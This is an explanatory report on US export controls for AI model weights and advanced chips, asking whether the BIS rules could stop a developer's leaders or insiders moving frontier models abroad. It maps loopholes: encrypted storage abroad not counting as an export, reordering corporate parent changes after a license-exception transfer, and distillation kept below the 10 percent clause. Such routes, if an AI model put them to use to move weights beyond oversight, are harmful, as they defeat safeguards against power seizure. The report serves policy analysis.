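# Export Controls on AI Model Weights and Advanced Chips: Could They Stop a Private Group Moving AI Abroad?

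## What export controls are, and what moving AI abroad involves

Export controls are laws that restrict what people may send, carry or disclose to other countries. In the United States, as Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025), the State Department licenses exports of weapons, the Treasury runs sanctions against particular countries and people, and the Commerce Department controls commercial goods that also have military uses. AI chips and models fall mainly under Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, decides on license applications and pursues violations. BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

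BIS has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, chiefly to China, since October 2022. In January 2025 it extended the controls to the weights of some closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. BIS never enforced the control on weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models, and in November 2026 BIS formally removed the control on weights. Officials had foreign rivals in mind throughout. The same law may also affect whether the leaders of an American AI company, or a few people inside it, could take its models and computing power to a country whose government would leave them alone.

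### How the regulations decide who needs a license

The EAR apply to "items", which include physical goods, software and technology. The rules define technology broadly, as information needed to develop, produce or use a thing. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* subjects every item in the United States to the rules, along with every US-origin item anywhere in the world. Foreign-made goods are also covered when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of their value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. The foreign direct product rules, explained below, cover some foreign-made goods with no American content. Published information is not covered, so an open-weight model, which anyone can download, is in a different legal position from a closed one.

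Most items subject to the EAR leave the country without a license, and BIS says that only a "relatively small percentage" of exports and reexports need a license application. To find out whether they need one, exporters start with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category, and BIS's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* assigns 3 to electronics and 4 to computers. The letter gives the type of item: A for equipment, D for software, and E for technology. So 3A090 covers electronic equipment, in this case advanced chips, and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them.

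The code for model weights was 4E091. The E meant that BIS classed weights as technology, like design documents and manufacturing know-how, rather than as software. This mattered because the rules on disclosure to foreigners inside the United States cover technology and source code but not compiled software. Items without their own entry are labeled EAR99. Exporters normally classify their own goods and are responsible for any mistakes, though they can ask BIS for a ruling.

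Whether an export needs a license depends on more than the item's classification. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five questions for exporters: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons project. For most entries, the exporter checks the item's reason for control against the destination in a table called the Country Chart, where an X means that the export needs a license. The user or the use can create a license requirement even where the chart shows none, including for EAR99 items.

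Chips show how the four facts interact. Under the rules in force since BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a server full of advanced chips generally needs a license to go to the United Arab Emirates but not to Germany. However, a sale to Germany does need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its corporate group, is headquartered in China, or if the seller knows that the German data center will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

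The regulations use several terms in a narrower or wider sense than ordinary speech does.

| Term | Meaning | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States by any means, including electronic transmission | An engineer in San Francisco uploads a closed model's weights to a server in Dubai. |
| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | A cloud company ships its advanced chips from Ireland to Saudi Arabia. |
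| In-country transfer | Giving an item a new user or a new use within one foreign country | A data center in Malaysia sells its AI servers to another Malaysian firm. |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency | A developer in Seattle gives a copy of controlled weights to an Indian engineer on a work visa. |
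| License exception | A standing permission to export without applying, if the exporter meets stated conditions | Under the January 2025 rule a developer could have sent controlled weights to a secure facility run by a company from a listed country. |
| Foreign direct product rule | A rule that brings items made abroad under the EAR because US technology, or equipment derived from it, went into making them | A factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip on American equipment, and the chip is subject to US rules when a French owner resells it. |

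The license exception in the table was called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows how such permissions usually work. Exporters did not have to apply, but the recipient's headquarters and the facility's location and security all had to meet the conditions. An exporter who relied on the exception without meeting every condition would have made an unlicensed export.

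Under these definitions, passing technology to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export of any kind. An insider who copies weights for an American accomplice in Texas may well be stealing trade secrets, but has not exported anything until the file crosses the border or a foreign person gets access to it.

The other concerns encryption. BIS does not count it as an export when someone sends, takes or stores unclassified technology or software abroad under end-to-end encryption that meets an approved standard, as long as no third party receives the means of decryption and nobody deliberately stores the file in a Country Group D:5 country (the arms-embargoed list, which includes China). Someone could therefore store an encrypted copy of a model on a server in Switzerland or the Gulf without that counting as an export. The protection ends when someone opens the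 file. Causing a release, even to oneself, needs the same authorization as an export to that person would, and so does handing over a password knowing that an unauthorized release will follow. But the weights could lawfully be abroad before anyone needed authorization, and opening the file there would take only a few keystrokes.

### Who might move

"Private group" can mean different sets of people. One is the leadership of a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable models. These leaders could act openly in the company's name, announcing a new headquarters or data center, hiring export lawyers and applying for any licenses they needed. The wording of the rules would determine what such a company could do, because breaking the rules would put its buildings, bank accounts and customers in the United States at risk.

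A few insiders, such as executives, researchers or security staff, could instead secretly copy the weights and send them to a server or an accomplice abroad. They would already have decided to deceive their employer, so a license requirement would hardly deter them unless somebody was likely to catch them and able to punish them.

The owners could also set up a new company in another country and let it buy chips, recruit the staff and take over the models piece by piece. Each step might be lawful by itself. Much would depend on how BIS defines "headquarters" and "ultimate parent".

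Writers on AI-enabled seizures of power worry about such groups because AI could reduce their need for other people's cooperation. Taking over a country has so far required the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of their work for whoever controlled the weights and the chips. A group that also moved abroad would be farther from the courts, regulators and colleagues who might have stopped it.

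### What there is to move

Moving AI abroad could involve the model weights, chips, rented computing power, remote access to a model, staff and their know-how, and the company's legal seat. These differ widely in how hard they are to move and how visible the move would be.

Weights are the easiest part to move abroad. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. A network line that carries 10 gigabits per second can send that in about 13 minutes. Real connections are somewhat slower, but even at half that speed the transfer takes less than half an hour. The file also fits on a drive small enough for a jacket pocket.

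Chips are harder to move than model weights. A cluster of 100,000 chips, at eight to a server, fills 12,500 servers. If each chip, with its share of networking and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site needs 150 megawatts, along with a substation and suitable buildings. Shipping and installing the equipment takes months, and freight companies, customs officers and the local electricity supplier would see it happening. A government that wanted to stop the move would have many chances to do so.

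A group with stolen weights but no cluster needs very little hardware to run one copy of the model. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a terabyte of weights, and a few more would provide the working memory to run the model. The group would need a large cluster to run many thousands of copies at once or to train a successor.

The group might not have to ship that cluster. It could rent computing power from an existing data center abroad and send only its software and data. The November 2026 rule covers rental only for certain customers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a license for chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau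 or a D:5 country. An American tenant is not one of those customers. Loading the weights onto the rented machines would still be an export of the weights, which may itself need a license.

With remote access, the weights stay on American servers, and users abroad send queries to the model and receive its answers. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on weights would not cover these users, and he thinks it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export at all. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote access to controlled technology. Members of a relocating group could use remote access to direct the model from another country, but the hardware would remain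 within reach of an American court order.

Export controls don't generally stop staff from travelling, but they can restrict what staff tell people. A conversation can count as a release, so an engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Abu Dhabi needs authorization just as she would to send him the document. This applies only to technology that BIS controls for that destination, and much of what makes a researcher valuable, such as judgment about which experiments to run, is hard to classify under any ECCN. BIS also regulates some work by US persons anywhere in the world, but only work related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and certain military-intelligence uses. Training a commercial language model for a foreign employer is not in itself covered.

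Moving a developer's legal seat abroad takes only paperwork. BIS's definition of an export includes a change of ownership or control only for spacecraft, so a developer that reincorporated abroad but kept all its servers in Oregon would not have exported anything. Other rules could still apply to it differently afterwards, because several depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

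### What the controls are for

Congress wrote the purposes of export control into the 2018 Act. Its statement of policy, in the US Code title *War and National Defense* (govinfo), begins with items that would add significantly to "the military potential of any other country" and so harm American security. It also covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction, acts of terrorism, threatening military programs, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and the preservation of US military superiority. The November 2026 rule has the same focus. BIS (2026) said when announcing the rule that it wanted to prevent buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

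The Act directs the president to control exports "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", so a license requirement binds an American company as much as a Chinese one. A few of the Act's listed purposes, such as countering terrorism and preventing the disruption of infrastructure, do not depend on a hostile government. But whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use, and officials designed those tests mainly to identify hostile states, their armed forces and the companies based there. An American developer with American owners that moves to a friendly country does not seem to fit any of these categories. The question here is whether controls aimed mainly at hostile states also bind a private group at home.

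## How the January 2025 rule controlled closed model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export model weights to any country, including allies. But it also contained an exception that let American companies keep their weights in almost any country without applying for a license. The control was therefore less suited to stopping an American company from leaving for a friendly country than the worldwide requirement suggests.

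### Which models the rule covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model whose training took 10^26 or more mathematical operations. Developers had to count the operations in the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but not those used to collect and select the data.

BIS gave a formula for calculating training compute. In a simple model, each parameter takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, for each item of training data. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes another 4. A model with N parameters trained on D items of data therefore uses 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model with 1 trillion parameters would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 ×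 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^26. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, which is open to dispute.

A developer could not stay below the rule's threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model was closed, the operations used to train it. Suppose a company had trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations and used its unpublished output to train a compact version with 5 × 10^24. The compact version would have counted as a model of more than 3 × 10^26 operations. A group that wanted to take abroad a smaller model that was cheaper to run would still have needed authorization.

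The rule did not control published weights. It also did not control closed models built on published weights, unless the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

BIS also left out closed models that were weaker than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them when a better model was free to download. However, the regulation set the limit in training operations rather than ability. The limit was the number of operations someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that scored as well as the best open model on widely used benchmarks. Any closed model trained with fewer was exempt. If the limit was 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 needed no license, even if its developer had secret methods that made it better than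 any open model. Developers could rely on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a ruling.

BIS added that the figure should not fall as training methods improved, so in practice it could only rise. In January 2025 the exemption made no difference, because BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), expected BIS to raise the 10^26 threshold itself over time.

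### How BIS would decide on applications

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the regulations required a license to export, reexport or transfer in-country any model that ECCN 4E091 covered. If the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside a short list of destinations, BIS would apply a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse the license unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to.

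The list consisted of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and whose companies could be expected to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. Most of the world was not on the list, including Switzerland, India and the Gulf states. Gibson Dunn pointed out that Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the European Union were also left off.

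BIS issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The explanation at the front does not always match the regulation that follows, which is the binding part. The presumption of denial depends on where the weights are going in the explanation, but on whose company receives them in the regulation. An American developer that applied to send weights to its own site in Dubai would therefore have faced a probable refusal under the explanation but not under the regulation. The explanation also includes a presumption of approval for the listed destinations, which the regulation does not include for weights.

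### Foreign staff in the United States

Giving controlled weights to a foreign engineer in Seattle is a deemed export. Because the rule required a license for every destination, American developers would have needed one for every foreign citizen who worked with their best models. BIS avoided this by exempting "permanent regular employees" of any nationality at companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed destination. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could have handled the weights without a license, but a short-term contractor or a visiting academic might not have qualified.

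The exemption covered only access, so an employee who uploaded the weights to a server abroad would have exported them, just as an outsider would have. But the rule did almost nothing to limit who inside an American company could hold the weights, so a faction planning to take them would have had the same access as before the rule.

### License Exception AIA

BIS allowed exporters of weights to use only one license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), in § 740.27. It had three conditions:

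- The company receiving the weights had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, in the United States or one of the 18 listed allies.
- The company was located outside Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries.
- The site that stored the weights met three paragraphs of security requirements.

If all three conditions held, the weights could be exported without a license. The exception depended mainly on the company's nationality, and the country where the servers were located hardly mattered unless it was in Country Group D:5.

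BIS was stricter about chips, which AIA covered only when a company from a listed destination received them in a listed destination. An American developer could therefore have sent its best model to its own data center in Abu Dhabi without asking BIS for permission, but the chips to run the model there would have needed another authorization, often within a quota.

BIS might not have known about the transfer. Section 740.27 required exporters who used AIA for chips, but not for weights, to obtain a signed certification from the buyer and, for large orders, send it to BIS. Exporters of weights had to keep records of using the exception, but they did not have to tell BIS.

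The word "or" in the first condition would have mattered to a company thinking of leaving. If a developer kept its head office in San Francisco but put a new holding company in Dubai at the top of the group, § 740.27(a)(3), read literally, would still have covered it, because its own headquarters had not moved. BIS, however, wrote in its explanation that exporters could not use AIA to send weights to a company whose ultimate parent was outside the list. Nobody had to settle the point, because BIS never enforced the rule.

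The rule was similarly unclear about local subsidiaries. Section 740.2 restricts license exceptions for certain countries, including those in Country Group D:4, such as the United Arab Emirates. For weights, it allowed AIA there only for entities "headquartered" in a listed destination, and it did not mention where an entity's ultimate parent was headquartered. BIS probably did not intend this omission. Still, an American developer that owned its Abu Dhabi servers directly would have had a stronger claim to the exception than one that owned them through an Emirati subsidiary.

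### What the storage site had to provide

The security requirements were paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748, BIS's guidelines for large data centers. The AGORA archive reproduces them in full.

Paragraph 14 set the basic standard for the building and its computers. The site had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's program for approving cloud services, along with nine further controls from the federal catalog that FedRAMP draws on. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year, and the company had to make the certificate available to BIS. The server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company also needed equipment and software to detect tampering, and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

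Paragraph 15 required the company to store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used, keep logs of how people used the model, and follow the National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI systems. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the company also had to determine the output rate the interface needed for its legitimate purpose, monitor the flow of data, and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface could give access only through a narrow, well-defined API (application programming interface, a channel through which other software sends requests to the model), and the company had to secure it against extraction.

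Sending a 1-terabyte model over six months means transferring about 64 kilobytes per second. A 10-gigabit line is roughly 20,000 times faster and could carry the same file in 13 minutes. An engineer at a site that followed these rules should not have been able to send the whole model to an outside server within an hour.

Paragraph 18 required the company to have a plan to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems. The company had to check people with unescorted access against US sanctions lists and exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a D:5 country, or for a party on certain US restricted lists. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting. The company also had to run a program to detect and manage insider threats, following guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security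 Agency.

These requirements would have made theft by a few employees harder, but only at sites abroad that relied on the exception. Storing weights in the United States is not an export, so the exception's conditions did not apply to the American servers where a developer would normally train its model. The company also ran the safeguards itself, so its own managers decided what output rate each interface needed and who was an insider threat. The vetting screened for ties to D:5 governments and sanctioned parties, so executives who wanted to take their own company's models elsewhere would have passed it easily.

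Companies would also have had time to prepare. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), most duties were to begin on May 15, 2025, 120 days after publication, and those in the three security paragraphs a year after publication. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, so no site ever had to meet the security requirements.

### Models trained or altered abroad

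BIS tried to prevent developers from avoiding the control by training their next model in another country. It wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, § 734.9(l), which treated the data center as a foreign factory and the chips and servers as its equipment. If a developer used controlled chips or servers to train a model of 10^26 operations outside the United States, the weights were subject to the EAR wherever they were going.

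An older foreign direct product rule already covered most advanced chips, because nearly all chip manufacturers depend on some American software or technology. Gibson Dunn called the new rule's scope "breathtaking" and concluded that few closed models anywhere would have fallen outside it.

The rule also covered versions of a model that someone had trained further, fine-tuned or quantized (stored with fewer bits per weight to save memory). BIS explained that this applied even if the later work took place on hardware outside the listed categories, so fine-tuning a foreign-trained model on uncontrolled machines would not have freed it from American law. Weights from an American training run were subject to the EAR in any case, as US-origin items.

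An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. A developer that trained a model on its own servers in the Emirates and kept it there would not have exported, reexported or transferred it, so it would not have needed a license for the weights. The rules on chips would have been a bigger obstacle. According to the text in AGORA, companies that received chips through BIS's program for approved data centers could not train a controlled model outside the listed destinations without permission. They could fine-tune one there, if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations, and run one for customers.

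Enforcement abroad was also doubtful. Gibson Dunn argued that BIS's use of foreign direct product rules had gone well beyond its ability to enforce them outside the United States. The firm also questioned whether foreign developers would know that BIS claimed jurisdiction over their models, or accept the claim if they did. An American developer that relocated would know about it, and would be easier to punish while it kept staff, money or customers in the United States.

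### Red flag 28 for cloud providers

Many developers train models on a cloud company's computers, and the cloud company then hands over the finished weights. If the developer is an American subsidiary of a company in China and receives the weights in the United States, the handover need not be an export. The subsidiary might then send the weights to its parent.

BIS responded by adding red flag 28 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists warning signs that exporters should look into before they go ahead. The new red flag applied to a provider of computing services that helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the 19 destinations. BIS warned that the weights were likely to leave the country, and that a provider could be guilty of aiding and abetting if the weights left without a license. The provider was supposed to ask whether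 the customer planned to export the model. If so, it had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

An American developer with an American parent would not have triggered red flag 28, and BIS only encouraged cloud companies to take similar care with domestic customers. If the developer's owners then created a new parent company in Singapore, the same training contract would have triggered the red flag, and the cloud provider would have had to start asking questions. This was one of the few parts of the rule that gave a private company a reason to notice that an AI developer was moving.

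### Four transfers of the same weights

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, well ahead of any open model, and keeps the weights in Oregon. ECCN 4E091 covers the weights, so each of the transfers below needs a license unless AIA applies.

| Where the weights go | Does AIA cover the transfer? | Must the developer apply for a license? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers in France | Yes, if the site meets paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 | No |
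| The developer's own servers in the United Arab Emirates | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
| An Emirati partner company | No, because its headquarters and ultimate parent are outside the list | Yes, and BIS presumes denial |
| A new parent company in a non-listed country, such as Singapore | No, for the same reason | Yes, and BIS presumes denial |

Section 740.27 applied the storage conditions to all weights and did not relax them for listed destinations, even allies such as France. If the French site had not met those conditions, the developer would have had to apply for a license to move the weights there, and would probably have received one.

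The move to the Emirates has the same result as the move to France, even though Emirati companies had almost no way to obtain the weights. The leaders of an American company could lawfully have put their best model in the Gulf, beyond the immediate reach of American courts, if they built a secure enough site and kept the company American.

The Emirati partner would have failed the test even if its servers had been in Paris. It could still have used the model as a customer, because BIS said the rule placed no new restrictions on using models through applications and APIs. It might also have rented space to the developer, since § 740.27 refers to the company that obtains the weights and the security of the facility, not to the owner of the building. In that case, the partner's staff could not have had access to the weights.

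Setting up the parent company in Singapore would not have been an export, and the developer would have needed a license only to send the parent a copy of the weights. If the weights had stayed in Oregon, the parent's directors would not have needed a license to tell the American subsidiary how to use them. But the new parent would have put the developer's other arrangements in doubt, because under BIS's explanation of AIA, the group could no longer have used that exception to send new models to its own servers in France or the Emirates.

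The order of events could therefore have determined whether the developer needed a license. Suppose it sends the weights to its own servers in Abu Dhabi while its ultimate parent is still American, then sets up an Emirati parent a year later. AIA covers the first step. The second step moves no files and, like the creation of the Singapore parent, is not an export. The same company keeps using the same servers. On this reading, the model ends up in the Emirates under an Emirati parent without anyone applying for a license. BIS could have replied that the parent was a new user, making the change an in-country transfer, or that a company that had planned both steps from the start was evading the rules. The rule does not address this case directly.

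An insider who secretly sent the file to an accomplice abroad could not have made these arguments. The accomplice's server would not have met the storage conditions, so AIA would not have applied. The thief would have committed an export violation as well as a theft. The control would have added to the punishment, but BIS could not have blocked the upload.

### BIS's reasons for the design

BIS concentrated on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish the basic design and supporting code, or others can work them out. The weights come only from months of training on thousands of advanced chips. Anyone who holds them can also remove the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks.

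BIS required licenses worldwide in response to smuggling. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and BIS thought the danger was greater with weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once. BIS also warned that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist organization, for example, the full abilities of an advanced model. It made the same argument for the presumption of denial. BIS thought models below 10^26 operations were not worth controlling because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers had models of their own.

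BIS had commercial reasons for the license exception. It concluded that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad, and store their models there, to serve foreign customers well. If the rule had prevented this, it could have weakened the American lead in AI that it was meant to protect. BIS also wanted the most advanced models to spread in stages, to allow time to study each generation and develop safety measures before the weights were widely available.

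In this reasoning, BIS did not treat the developer as a possible threat. It listed who could use a closed model: the original developer, people who negotiated access with the developer or with a company offering the model, and malicious actors who had stolen the weights. It regarded developers' tight control of their best models as a safeguard.

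## Whether a training-compute threshold catches the capability that matters

The Bureau of Industry and Security used the number of training operations to decide which model weights to control. That number is a good guide to how much hardware a developer needed but a poorer guide to what the finished model can do, and the gap has widened since January 2025.

### What the count includes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Under the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens for the model's 405 billion parameters. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations with a model of that size.

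In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. This has elements of both fine-tuning, which counted toward the total, and data collection, which did not. BIS's technical notes don't mention reinforcement learning, but the 10 percent clause on unpublished model output seems to cover a model that trains on its own attempts. If it does, developers had to count the operations used to generate those attempts.

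The threshold did not count the computing used for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. A developer could therefore have used 10^27 operations to find a better method and 9 × 10^25 to train the final model, and the model would have stayed below the threshold.

### What 10^26 operations takes in hardware

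Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation, so an H100 scores about 15,800. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 high-end chips, which works out to about the same score per chip.

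Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 percent of their maximum, each does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach the training-compute threshold, while a cluster of 1,700 chips, the most that one foreign buyer could receive in a year under the January 2025 rule's exception for small orders, would take more than four and a half years. So initially, only the owners of a few giant clusters could realistically reach the threshold.

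It soon became a much smaller share of those owners' computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the computing power of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. Three million H100s could do 10^26 operations in about a day.

### How many models have passed the threshold

When BIS wrote the rule, probably no model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie described that threshold as roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates, the highest of which for a model released before 2025 is 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

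The first model above the threshold in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI trained with about 4.6 × 10^26 operations and released in February 2025. The data, which run to mid-2025, include one other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25, which would put the model below the threshold.

The figure for late 2026 is a forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of new models. Its central estimate was that about 30 models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The forecast for the start of 2030 was more than 200.

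These counts differ from the number of models that would have needed a license. Epoch AI counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions once, whereas each closed version would have been a separate item under the rule. But the forecast also includes open-weight models, which the rule exempted, and closed models that would have been released from control because of the best open model. This second exemption could have grown quickly, because Chinese open-weight models were already close behind American ones released only months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026).

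Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a model exceeds the threshold. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so given an average error, that model could be above or below the threshold.

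### Distillation

*The Closing Window* (2026) says a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Its main concern is the first condition, because developers may learn to spread one training run across many small clusters that nobody monitors. BIS counted total operations wherever they took place, so spreading out a run would not have lowered the count, but it would have made the run harder to notice.

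Distillation threatens the second condition. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. BIS anticipated this with the clause that added a closed teacher's training compute to the student's total. A developer who used several closed teachers had to count the one with the most training compute.

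The clause applied only above 10 percent, however, and 10 percent of a modern training run is a lot of text. Suppose a student model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training takes 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. If the developer's best closed model had generated 9 percent of the tokens, that would be 1.35 trillion tokens, about as much text as ten million books, and the teacher's training would not have counted toward the threshold.

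A developer could also have published the teacher's answers as a dataset. The clause covered only unpublished data, so the student could have trained entirely on that dataset without triggering it. Competitors could have used the dataset too, which is a serious drawback for a company but perhaps not for a group that cares more about moving abroad than about its market share.

Compact models this far below the line were already on sale in 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, because they are so small. Their size does not establish how much of a larger model's ability they kept. A student model may match its teacher on the kinds of problems it trained on and do much worse on others, so how much the lost ability matters depends on what the group wants the model for.

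BIS would have struggled to enforce the clause because exporters could classify their own models, and nobody can tell from a student model's weights what data it was trained on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found the same weakness in three jurisdictions' compute thresholds. All three relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them or detecting distillation.

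### Better training methods

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one way to measure this, which is to group models of similar capability and look for later ones that used less compute than the first to reach that level. A common estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, so the cost of training a model to a given capability falls nearly fourfold a year.

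At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2027.

| H100-class chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 1.1 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 4.7 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |

The buyer with 1,700 chips could now train in half a year what would once have taken nearly five years. The result depends heavily on how fast the compute needed falls. If it fell tenfold a year, the same buyer would need less than three weeks.

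A small group may not benefit this much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) used experiments and scaling calculations to divide the progress between 2017 and 2023 among individual innovations. Two of them accounted for 88 percent of the estimated gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as training runs get larger, so part of the apparently steady progress may come from the growth in run size. If later innovations work the same way, a group with a small cluster would gain less than threefold a year.

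The group could still discover new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing needed to develop each. Half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, though the requirements for the more demanding ones are doubling each year. Researchers can find a method using a few chips even if it helps most when run on many. Those who move abroad also take the methods they already know.

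### More computing power at run time

A model can also do better after training if it uses more computing power on each task. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and AI agents may work on one problem for hours. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. The 100-billion-parameter student would use 2 × 10^14 operations on a 1,000-token answer, and about 100 times as many if it first wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Its training compute would be the same either way.

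This extra work weakens the link between training compute and performance that the threshold depends on. Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because those scores may also reflect computing at run time. Capacity for such work is also growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

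*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds help identify models that may be highly capable, but do not govern what happens after training. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier ability from below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using a lot of computing at run time.

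A group that relied on this method would need many chips abroad, so the rules on chips and rental would matter more to it than the rule on weights. According to the text in AGORA, BIS would not have stopped approved data centers from renting out computing power to run models unless it had placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

### How much a group could take below the line

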